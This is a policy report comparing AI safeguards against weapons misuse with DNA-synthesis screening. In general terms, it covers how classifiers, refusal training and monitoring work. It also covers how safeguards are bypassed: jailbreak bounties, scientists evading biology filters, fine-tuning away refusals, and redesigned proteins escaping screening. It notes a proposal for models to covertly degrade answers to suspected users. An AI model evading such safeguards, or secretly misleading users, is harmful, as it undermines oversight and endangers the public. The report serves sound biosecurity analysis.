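# Restricting AI information or controlling materials: which better reduces chemical and biological weapons risk

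## What the two kinds of control act on

Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic substances. Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or other agents of disease, or toxins that living things produce. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention forbid them. A treaty does little to stop a person or group determined to break it, so governments also rely on the knowledge being hard to master and the materials being hard to get. AI systems can affect how hard the knowledge is to master. A chatbot that can explain a laboratory procedure, or work out why someone's attempt at one failed, may help that person carry out an attack they otherwise could not.

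Information control limits what dangerous knowledge or help an AI system gives, or who can use the system. Supply-chain control limits or records who obtains the materials, equipment or laboratory services a weapon would need. The two can be used together, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists training-data filters and screening of commercial DNA orders under a single heading. But regulators, companies and laboratories have limited money and patience, and the two kinds of control stop different people at different times.

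### From intent to harm

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) describes a biological attack as a chain of steps. As *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises it, someone forms a malicious or reckless intention, develops it into a biological idea, turns the idea into data such as a genome, turns the data into something alive, grows and tests it, and disperses it. A chemical attack follows much the same path, but without a genome. Comparing controls requires only four stages after the intention.

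| Stage | What the attacker needs | Information control | Supply-chain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and knowledge | A workable plan and a grasp of the science | Acts directly, by withholding answers or access | Hardly acts |
| Acquisition | Materials, equipment, laboratory services | Limits advice on what to obtain | Acts directly, by checking the order and the buyer |
| Production | Procedures that work, practical skill, recovery from failures | Limits coaching and troubleshooting | Limits equipment and outside laboratory work |
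| Delivery | A means of release | Limits planning advice | Acts only where the attacker must buy something traceable |

Much of an AI system's value to an attacker may come after the initial search for information, when a procedure has failed and the person carrying it out does not know why. Information control therefore applies to troubleshooting as well as to planning. A system that refuses to supply a plan but still helps to fix a failing one leaves much of the risk in place.

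Supply-chain control acts mainly at the point where a digital design becomes physical material. For biology, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) places that point at synthetic DNA, since a biological design harms nobody until someone makes it. DNA supply is therefore a candidate chokepoint, a step that most routes to a weapon pass through and that few suppliers control. The matching safeguard is synthesis screening, which means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the supplier makes or ships anything. Sandbrink argued that governments should make screening mandatory, and ranked it among the most effective responses to the risks from AI itself. He based this on a judgement about where the bottleneck lies and had no measurement of how many attackers screening would stop.

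Different organisations are responsible for these controls. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) assigns training data, model parameters and refusals to AI developers, order screening to DNA companies, the screening of DNA made on benchtop synthesizers to the manufacturers of those machines, and the final human approval to laboratories. Benchtop synthesizers make custom DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory. The review lists a current gap for each of these controls.

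An attacker has to complete every stage, so in principle one fully effective barrier at any stage would stop the attack. Real barriers are imperfect, and how much an imperfect one helps depends on how hard the other stages are for that particular attacker.

### Tacit knowledge

The need for tacit knowledge is an obstacle that falls under neither kind of control. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in an explainer on AI and biological risk that producing a biological agent is a long process that takes laboratory experience as well as information.

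How much AI reduces this obstacle depends on the kind of tacit knowledge, and Sandbrink distinguishes three. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, like the muscle memory of using a pipette, and a chatbot may do little to provide it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that could be written down but have not been. "Communal" knowledge arises when people from several specialities work together. An AI assistant that draws on many fields and answers questions as they come up could plausibly supply much of the weak and communal kinds. Laboratory robots that take instructions in ordinary language could eventually reduce the need for the somatic kind. Sandbrink adds that if AI makes the work look achievable, more people may try, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds even if nobody becomes more skilled.

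Specialists disagree about how much a lack of hands-on skill still limits people trying to make these weapons. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, and that hands-on execution remains a substantial obstacle in controlled laboratory studies. They also cite Brent and McKelvey, who argue that researchers have overstated the tacit-knowledge barrier and so understated the danger. Both kinds of control matter more as the skill barrier falls, because withholding information or materials achieves little if a lack of skill would stop the person anyway.

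### Why chemicals and pathogens differ

A chemical agent does not reproduce, so the amount an attacker makes and delivers limits the harm. An attacker who wants to hurt many people therefore needs large quantities of the agent and of its precursors, the chemicals used to make it. A supplier may notice when a new customer wants far more than any ordinary use would explain, and an authority that collects records from many suppliers can spot orders that look innocent individually but suspicious together.

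A transmissible pathogen multiplies in the people it infects and spreads to others, so one small acquisition may be enough. The size of an order then gives almost no warning, and screening has to rely on what the item is and who wants it. Sandbrink suggests that biological risks may exceed chemical ones for this reason. A chemical supplier who misses one modest purchase lets through a fraction of what a large attack would need, whereas a DNA company that misses one order may let through the decisive item.

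Quantity matters for some biological weapons as well as chemical ones, because some biological agents do not spread from person to person and toxins do not multiply.

AI can also contribute ideas for chemical weapons. Chan and colleagues describe a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed to propose toxic molecules. It listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours. Making a stock of any of them still takes precursors, equipment and skill.

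### Who the attacker is

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that the same information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in those of a would-be terrorist who lacks the means to use it. There is little point in hiding easily rediscovered facts from a few sophisticated adversaries, who could work them out themselves, but publicising those facts can be risky when there are many unsophisticated adversaries.

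Untrained individuals are the most numerous potential attackers and the least capable. Chan and colleagues judge that people acting alone gain mainly information and troubleshooting from AI, and are still limited by their own expertise. They also tend to have no institution to vouch for them, so they should be the easiest to catch through customer screening, which verifies a buyer's identity and checks whether the purchase has a legitimate purpose.

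A trained individual, such as someone who studied biology at university, may gain more from AI than a novice because they can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers. A specialist in the relevant field already has the competence and gains mostly speed and breadth. Organised groups can pool skills and premises to turn advice into a working operation.

Both kinds of control have difficulty stopping insiders, people with legitimate access to a laboratory and its stocks. Their credentials are genuine, so they will pass a supplier's credential check, and an AI developer that gives vetted researchers fuller access may well include them.

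States have the longest record of pursuing these weapons, and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes government programmes that applied the best science of their day to biological weapons. AI probably adds proportionately little to what such programmes can already do, though Chan and colleagues warn that even a modest gain could be large in absolute terms when a state has specialist staff and advanced facilities. Neither kind of control does much to hinder a government that can train its own models and make its own materials.

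In the model in *Who Should We Fear More*, if a biological event occurred, the most likely perpetrator would be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more common. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the future risk to poorly resourced people and groups, on the grounds that many would have the motive if the technology became widely available. The post, which is one person's judgement, concludes that society should prioritise DNA synthesis screening and better safeguards on AI. But both controls constrain weaker attackers most, so deciding that weaker attackers matter most does not show which control to prefer.

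### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

The broadest official review of the evidence is the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations. It is fairly definite that general-purpose AI systems can give detailed information relevant to chemical and biological weapons, tailor it to a user's situation faster than an internet search would, and help with laboratory errors. In one study, a model from OpenAI did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. That comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because the test involved answering questions, not carrying out experiments. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model answered 43.8% of the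 questions on this Virology Capabilities Test correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities.

Bengio and colleagues are much less sure about the resulting danger. Some experts hold that novices still face significant challenges in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Supply-chain control acts on the equipment and materials, while the procedures depend on tacit knowledge. Evidence of uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than without it, was mixed. Older studies found little or none, while a newer one found substantial help on stand-in tasks. Several developers nonetheless added safeguards to models they released in 2025, as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out meaningful assistance to novices. The safeguards do not prove that the models could provide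 such assistance.

The uncertainty has several causes, which more testing will only partly address. Laws and treaty obligations limit what researchers may test, so they usually measure performance on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Developers withhold some results as too sensitive to publish. Most evaluations look at one tool at a time, whereas a real attacker might combine several. Researchers have studied chemical risk less than biological risk, so any conclusion about it rests on less evidence. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or makes weapons attainable for novices.

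The underlying studies used models from 2025 or earlier. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports a firmer statement from April 2026, when participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that AI's improving capabilities in tasks such as pathogen design are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. The warning is significant as expert opinion, but it adds no new measurements.

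### What would make one control "better"

The most important criterion is how much a control reduces the risk from a given actor beyond what other obstacles already do. Counts of refused questions or flagged orders do not measure this, because refusing a student who is writing an essay does not reduce risk, and neither does blocking a purchase by someone who would have failed at the next step.

Another factor is substitution, or how easily an attacker can get the same thing elsewhere. Someone refused by one AI system may turn to another or to the published literature, and a buyer refused by one supplier may look for a second supplier or a different material. Chan and colleagues treat it as an open question whether an openly released model adds anything to what an adversary could already get from published sequences and search tools.

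Coverage, the share of AI systems or suppliers that a control reaches, is incomplete for both kinds of control. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that some DNA providers do not screen their orders. Gaps in coverage do the most damage where attackers can easily switch to another tool or supplier, because they need only one that is unguarded.

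Reversibility is the ability to correct a mistake. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten a safeguard or close an account. It cannot do so with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Chan and colleagues observe that once the parameters are public, no safeguard that depends on the developer's control can be enforced. Suppliers of materials can tighten their rules for the next order, but they may be unable to recover what they have already shipped.

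A control also has to keep working as AI improves. Better open-weight models would weaken restrictions on closed ones. AI could weaken supply-chain control too. Sandbrink expects biological design tools to undermine screening based on similarity to known hazards, and automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs after getting past screening.

The last criterion is the burden on legitimate users, who vastly outnumber attackers. The Frontier Model Forum lists drawbacks of both approaches. Automated filters can block genuine scientific questions, and removing hazardous material from training data may also make a model less useful for vaccine work. Identity checks on buyers of sensitive materials add paperwork and can raise the cost of access for researchers. Identity checks on AI users raise privacy concerns and can shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

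## How AI developers restrict dangerous information

AI developers can remove hazardous material from a model's training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second model to block dangerous exchanges, monitor accounts, reserve some abilities for verified researchers, and keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) private. Only the first of these measures changes what the model learns. The others limit who can access what it has learned, so they work only while the developer keeps control of the model.

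### Removing hazardous material before training

Language models learn from large amounts of text, so a developer can remove hazardous documents from that text before training. These include weaponisation procedures and detailed protocols for engineering pathogens. According to the Frontier Model Forum, keyword lists catch documents that contain particular terms, and trained classifiers catch subtler ones. If this works, the model has little hazardous information to reveal, however a user phrases the question. The protection also remains when someone else runs the model, though it may not last if they can train it further.

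Deciding what to delete from the training data is the hard part, because some dangerous material also supports vaccine work. A model can also infer a dangerous conclusion from documents that are each harmless. Some, but not all, of the Forum's member companies mention data filtering in their safety frameworks.

Developers can also try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model after training, a process called unlearning. They check the result with tests such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Chan and colleagues describe one method that lowered a model's score on this test while largely preserving its general ability. A low score is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because researchers examining models' internal workings have still found hazardous information after unlearning seemed to have succeeded.

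A more drastic proposal is to teach the model plausible but false instructions, so that anyone who followed them would fail. The Forum warns that this could also mislead honest researchers and make the model less reliable in ways that are hard to predict.

### Training the model to refuse

A developer that cannot remove the knowledge can train the model not to share it. The developer can give the model many examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals, which it learns to imitate. It can also have people, or a second AI system that follows written principles, compare possible answers, and then reward the model for producing the preferred kind. Testers look for dangerous requests that the model still answers, and the developer adds those to the training.

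Refusal training mainly stops direct requests, such as a question about how to build a weapon or obtain a dangerous pathogen. It is less effective against requests that look like ordinary science, because the model usually has only the conversation to judge them by. It also leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, so anyone who can train the model further can undo the refusals. Refusal training therefore relies on people using the model as the developer left it. A company can be fairly sure of this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights.

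### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous, so it does not depend on the main model's judgement. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one in unusual detail. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost every biology question. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user therefore loses only the difference in ability between the two models. How much protection this gives depends on how much less Opus 5 could help an attacker.

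Anthropic builds the classifier by writing rules on what to allow and what to block, producing training examples from those rules, training the classifier on the examples and checking the results. In August 2026, it announced a new version with rules that describe harmless uses in more detail. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. It still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

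Every classifier misses some dangerous requests and blocks some innocent ones. Unless the classifier improves, a developer who reduces one kind of error usually has to accept more of the other. Classifiers also work only where the company can monitor each request and answer, so they don't restrict copies of the model running outside its systems.

A classifier protects only the conversations it is connected to, even on a company's own servers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in this coverage that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, so the same gap in the public service would probably have been worse.

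### Why intent is hard to infer

A vaccine researcher and an attacker may type the same question, and a system that receives only the text must either help both or refuse both. Many questions in biology are like this. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

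The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in every million people who ask biology questions is an attacker, and that a classifier catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would probably flag the one attacker, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so any given flagged person would almost certainly be innocent. The developer could require stronger signs of danger before blocking anything, but then it would miss more attackers.

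For Fable 5, Anthropic largely stopped trying to judge intent and instead blocked questions by subject. The classifier blocks dual-use questions, whose answers could serve good or harmful ends, no matter who asks them. Anthropic reasoned that misuse in this field could be catastrophic, so it accepted that the policy would frustrate honest biologists. To better distinguish honest users from malicious ones, a developer needs information beyond the question, such as what else the person has asked or who they are.

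### Monitoring accounts

Account monitoring tracks a user's activity over time, because a pattern across many sessions may reveal a purpose that no single request shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some involving biological misuse and conventional weapons. In one case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to seek goods with both civilian and military uses, and each request for a price or a supplier looked mundane on its own. When Anthropic's investigators find a violation, they ban the accounts involved and use what they learn to adjust the safeguards. Where appropriate, they also share information with authorities and other companies.

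Monitoring often catches misuse only after the model has given some help. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, but by then the group had already built a simulation toolkit that could run without Claude. Closing an account ends the assistance, but the person keeps what they have learned. It should therefore hinder someone who needs help throughout a long project more than someone who needed one crucial answer.

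Even a full investigation may leave intent unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that Anthropic reported in September 2026 on working scientists who had bypassed its biological safeguards, including its regional restrictions. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

Monitoring also works only if the developer keeps records and someone examines them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, some business customers can use that model without Anthropic retaining their data, which presumably leaves investigators with less evidence. A more experimental idea from the Frontier Model Forum is for the system to quietly slow down or give worse answers to a user who keeps seeking dangerous information. This would waste the time of a user who did not notice, but it could badly mislead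 an honest researcher flagged by mistake.

Outside testers still sometimes get past model safeguards. Developers reply that no single layer has to stop every attempt. Someone who gets past the refusals still faces the classifier, and repeated attempts give the monitoring team more chances to notice, so imperfect layers can still make misuse harder. This argument is strongest if the layers fail for different reasons. A request that reads like ordinary research may get past both the refusal training and the classifier, in which case the second layer adds less protection than it seems to. The Forum says that developers generally combine several layers, but it does not say which combination works best, because researchers are still studying how well the layers withstand new kinds of attack.

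Developers also pay people to find weaknesses before attackers do. The Congressional Research Service reports that OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak" of ChatGPT's biological safeguards, a single technique that works across many questions. Anthropic ran bounties against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. It has since built an automated testing system and compared its results with those from the bounties, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers.

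### Wider access for verified researchers

A developer that knows who is asking can give a vaccine researcher an answer that it withholds from a stranger. Anthropic (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is available only through restricted programmes and has safeguards that allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

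In September 2026 Anthropic announced a programme, developed with the US government, for access to Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the first participants in a programme of this kind have enrolled. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program also gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. These programmes are too new to show how well their checks work.

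Verifying users' credentials can keep out an attacker who has none while letting a researcher ask the same question. It closely resembles the screening of customers by DNA suppliers and, like that screening, is weak against insiders. Someone using a stolen identity may also pass. Verification also depends on the developer controlling every way to access the model.

Developers can also control access in cruder ways. They can first release a model to a small group that they monitor closely, although monitoring becomes harder as the group grows. They can block users in sanctioned countries, but sanctions lists only loosely match the actual threat.

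### Keeping the weights private and secure

If a model's weights are published or stolen, its developer cannot enforce safeguards on the copies. Someone with a copy could run the model without a classifier and train away its refusals. Chan and colleagues therefore call control of access the most important of the layers.

Information control therefore includes ordinary security, such as guarding data centres and limiting who can access the systems that hold model weights. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, as it builds more of its own facilities.

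Weight security matters mainly against adversaries able to break into a well-defended company, most obviously states. It does not restrict what an ordinary user can ask. Such adversaries probably need an AI model's help less than a novice does, but a stolen copy could spread to people who need that help more.

### When a developer decides that safeguards are needed

Strict safeguards hinder honest users, so developers try to match the strictness to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing risk as their models become more capable. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2.

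A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background and limits the threshold to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

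Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The CB-1 decision is precautionary. Anthropic said of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold, and it judged Opus 5.5 broadly as capable as earlier models that it had conservatively treated as passing.

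For CB-2, Anthropic used expert testers as well as automated tests. The experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce human experts.

Anthropic places all five of the models below in the same category, CB-1 but not CB-2, yet their safeguards differ.

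| Claude model | Who can use it | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | General users | Block help with known weapons and restrict dual-use research |
| Mythos 5.1 | Approved users | Adapted to support life-science and cybersecurity work |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | General users | Block help with known weapons |

The restrictions differ because some models could help a skilled user more than others. Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities that matter for novel weapons, so it allows them to help with more research biology. Its 2025 models were weaker still, and their safeguards were meant mostly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company thus tightens restrictions as a model approaches the CB-2 threshold, before the model crosses it.

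Anthropic has also reworded its CB-2 threshold. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' published terms, the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer wording, the test is whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet.

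The wording matters because some models are already close to the CB-2 threshold. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 calls the finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also says that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry is close to CB-1. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first applied the level in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and did the same for GPT-5 in August. In May 2026, OpenAI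 published a governance framework that, according to the Congressional Research Service, covers how the company assesses and mitigates risks, including chemical and biological ones.

Both companies assess their own models and have a commercial reason to find that a model falls below a threshold. At the lower threshold, though, both have so far tended to be cautious.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and their safeguards are much less developed than those of chatbots. A user typically supplies a sequence or describes a structure, and the tool returns a prediction or a new design. The user usually makes no request in words that the tool could refuse, and the model has no representation of why the user wants the result. Chan and colleagues conclude that refusal training transfers poorly to these tools,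 so protection has to come from the training data, output checks and access controls.

Those controls are often absent. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of 57 leading tools examined in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Among the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, which suggests that developers were not holding back the more hazardous tools.

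Developers who want to publish a tool can still filter its training data. Evo 2's developers trained the model on DNA from across all forms of life but left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored some of the ability the model lacked because of this filtering.

The alternative is managed access, in which the developer keeps the tool on its own servers and decides who may use it. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, accepts that this clearly improves security, because the developer can monitor use and prevent further training. Rivera still thinks it is probably the wrong measure for current tools. Many come from academic groups that could not afford to run such a system, and other scientists need to build on them. Security experts also haven't specified the threats clearly enough for developers to know which tools to restrict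 or who should have access.

Some protein-design researchers see little danger in designs alone, because finding one that works takes extensive laboratory testing. Rivera agrees that this is true for now, but he expects better tools to reduce the testing needed. He also thinks catching a threat at the design stage would be more effective than waiting until someone has made it.

The results so far fit parts of both views. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of these viruses worked. No published study has reported a new human pathogen designed by AI and validated in the laboratory.

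Chatbots may make these design tools easier to use by operating them on someone's behalf. A chatbot's developer could block requests to automate a dangerous design, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that it is hard to define which uses to permit. The block also would not affect someone who runs an open tool directly. Rivera recommends that US agencies define which capabilities are of concern, and that national laboratories build computing facilities that can host riskier tools under managed access. He also wants DNA suppliers to keep updating their screening so that it can recognise hazardous designs that resemble no known sequence of concern.

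## How DNA suppliers screen orders and customers

Restrictions on an AI system limit what someone can learn or design with it. A DNA supplier gets involved later, when that person needs physical material. For example, a biologist at a small university who wants a gene for a vaccine project sends a manufacturer a text file containing the sequence, and later receives a tube of DNA. Synthesis screening happens after she sends the file and before the DNA arrives.

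### One order from start to finish

Screening starts when a customer opens an account and gives a name, institution, email address, phone number and shipping address. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules and guidance issued in 2024 by the US and UK governments, the DNA industry and an international standards body. Under all four, companies should verify every customer's identity and look more closely at anyone who orders a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Most customers never order one, so they face only light, basic checks. Staff compare the name with government watchlists, confirm that the email address works and matches the institution, and look up the shipping address on a map.

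Software then compares the biologist's sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It also works out which protein the DNA would produce and compares that, because different stretches of DNA can produce the same protein. Under the industry's common protocol, a human expert reviews any worrying match and either accepts the order, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or rejects it (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, found a similar routine in 18 interviews with DNA companies and others in the field, though some companies check customers before letting them submit an order.

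Vaccine research often requires genes from dangerous viruses, so the biologist's order may well produce a match. The company then has to establish that she is a genuine researcher with a legitimate use for this sequence. Staff look for publications, grants, permits and a profile on the university's website. They may also ask the university's biosafety officer to approve the order. If the officer approves it, the company does not need to assess the planned use itself, according to guidance from IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that supports screening.

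This follow-up relies heavily on judgement. Carter and colleagues report that customers asked how they will use an order often write only "research purposes". Some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, and researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses even at well-established universities. An honest scientist can therefore look suspicious. The reviewer may also know little about the organism, since an expert on one pathogen may not know the legitimate uses of another.

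If doubts remain, the company can refuse the order. Since 2010, US guidance has advised companies to report unresolved concerns to the FBI, whose field offices have coordinators for weapons of mass destruction. Epstein and colleagues note that companies find reporting difficult because they need customers to trust them with confidential research. But if a company refuses an order without telling anyone, the buyer can try another supplier.

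Finally, the company files the results. Members of the industry's main consortium keep their sequence-screening records for at least eight years, while the US health department's 2023 guidance recommends at least three years for orders that contain sequences of concern. The records could help investigators trace a shipment after it has left, and the prospect of being traced may deter some buyers.

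### False alarms and missed threats

A false positive is a harmless order that the screening flags, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it lets through. False positives are common partly because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones. A gene for a routine cell function may closely match one in a pathogen and still be of no use to an attacker.

A legal definition based on genetic resemblance can cover too much. In 2004 the US Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, and defined that virus to include any virus with at least 85% of its gene sequence. Epstein and colleagues explain that this arguably covered vaccinia, the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that an ordinary order could involve them in a serious felony.

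False positives are also expensive, because an expert has to examine each one. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, a 2024 paper on the revision of the US guidance, reports that many commenters on the guidance called this manual review the greatest cost of screening. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing human analysis with software that would check orders against a preselected list, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the proposal within months after criticism.

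Screening misses a dangerous sequence when it is absent from the databases or too different from the sequences in them. Flagging weaker matches would catch more dangerous sequences but also produce more false positives, a trade-off that AI classifiers also face. Adding more pathogens to the list also increases false positives if the company treats every gene from a listed organism as suspect.

Screening sequences by their predicted function, regardless of which organism they most resemble, could reduce both kinds of error. Reviewers could then clear a routine gene from a dangerous microbe and flag a toxin gene from an unlisted organism. The idea is old, but a 2010 National Academies study concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence whether it would cause disease, and the US guidance of that year kept relying on lists of regulated agents. The 2023 guidance defined sequences of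 concern by their contribution to disease or toxicity, whether or not the organism was regulated.

AI has made the change more urgent, since design tools can produce proteins that resemble no natural one. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues found that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could escape some screening software, and a later software fix caught all but about 3% of them. The danger depends on whether the redesigned proteins would work. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes that a few harmless proteins altered in a similar way did not reliably keep their function in laboratory tests. That is mildly reassuring, but the *Science* paper used design tools from 2023, and later tools may do better.

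Function-based screening still lacks an agreed standard. IFP says that an industry consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk and that the result is ready for regulators to adopt. Epstein and colleagues wrote the same month that the consortium had not yet issued any standards or test sets. In October 2026, Ram complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that US companies were facing a function-based standard without the official guidance they needed to apply it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that regulators test what a screening tool can detect rather than rely on a fixed list of sequences, which may soon be out of date. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been developing benchmarks for such tests.

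### The case for DNA as a chokepoint

Sandbrink argued for mandatory screening because he judged that synthetic DNA is where a biological design becomes dangerous. IFP makes the argument more systematically. Its writers and their research partners spent several months assessing more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA.

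They give three reasons for focusing on DNA. First, almost anyone engineering a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic needs synthetic DNA. Most other supplies are needed only for some pathogens, so an attacker could switch to one that doesn't require them. Second, a DNA order reveals more about its purpose than an order for common laboratory equipment does. Any supplier can ask who a buyer is, but a DNA supplier can also see whether the buyer wants part of a dangerous virus or a harmless fluorescent protein. Third, gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so an attacker can't easily make it at home, and relatively few companies sell it.

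IFP counts roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA worldwide.

| Location | Share of gene-length DNA providers |
|---|---|
| China | 33% |
| United States | 25% |
| European Union | 11% |
| Elsewhere | About 31% |

Rules in three jurisdictions could therefore reach about 70% of these companies. The share of orders covered could differ, because one large manufacturer may fill far more orders than a dozen small ones. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US accounts for around 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases, so foreign companies would have a strong reason to meet American requirements even if their own countries had none.

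Up to five times as many companies make shorter pieces of DNA as make longer ones, so the market for shorter pieces is less concentrated. Shorter pieces also give reviewers less sequence to evaluate. Benchtop synthesizers would weaken the chokepoint further if they became common.

Staff at Sentinel Bio wrote the IFP report, which ranks DNA screening first among the safeguards it compares. They have an interest in that conclusion because Sentinel Bio is a non-profit that funds DNA screening, has promoted it for years, and has backed a company developing function-based screening. This doesn't make the assessment wrong, and their specialist knowledge probably improved it, but an independent repeat of the comparison would be valuable.

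Sentinel Bio has since qualified its position. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, November 2026), it says that recent technical advances mean screening gene-length orders is no longer a sufficient safeguard on its own. It remains optimistic that better screening can keep up, but says it would give the work lower priority if screening no longer could.

### Routes that need no synthetic DNA

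IFP's claim is about engineering pathogens that could cause a pandemic, which is narrower than biological weapons as a whole. An attacker would not need to order a pathogen's genome if they could obtain the pathogen from nature, steal it from a laboratory, or work somewhere that already holds it. DNA screening cannot detect any of these because no order reaches the supplier.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes a related objection in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on new US screening rules. She worries that focusing on synthetic DNA leaves other routes to dangerous pathogens open, since scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help however an outbreak began.

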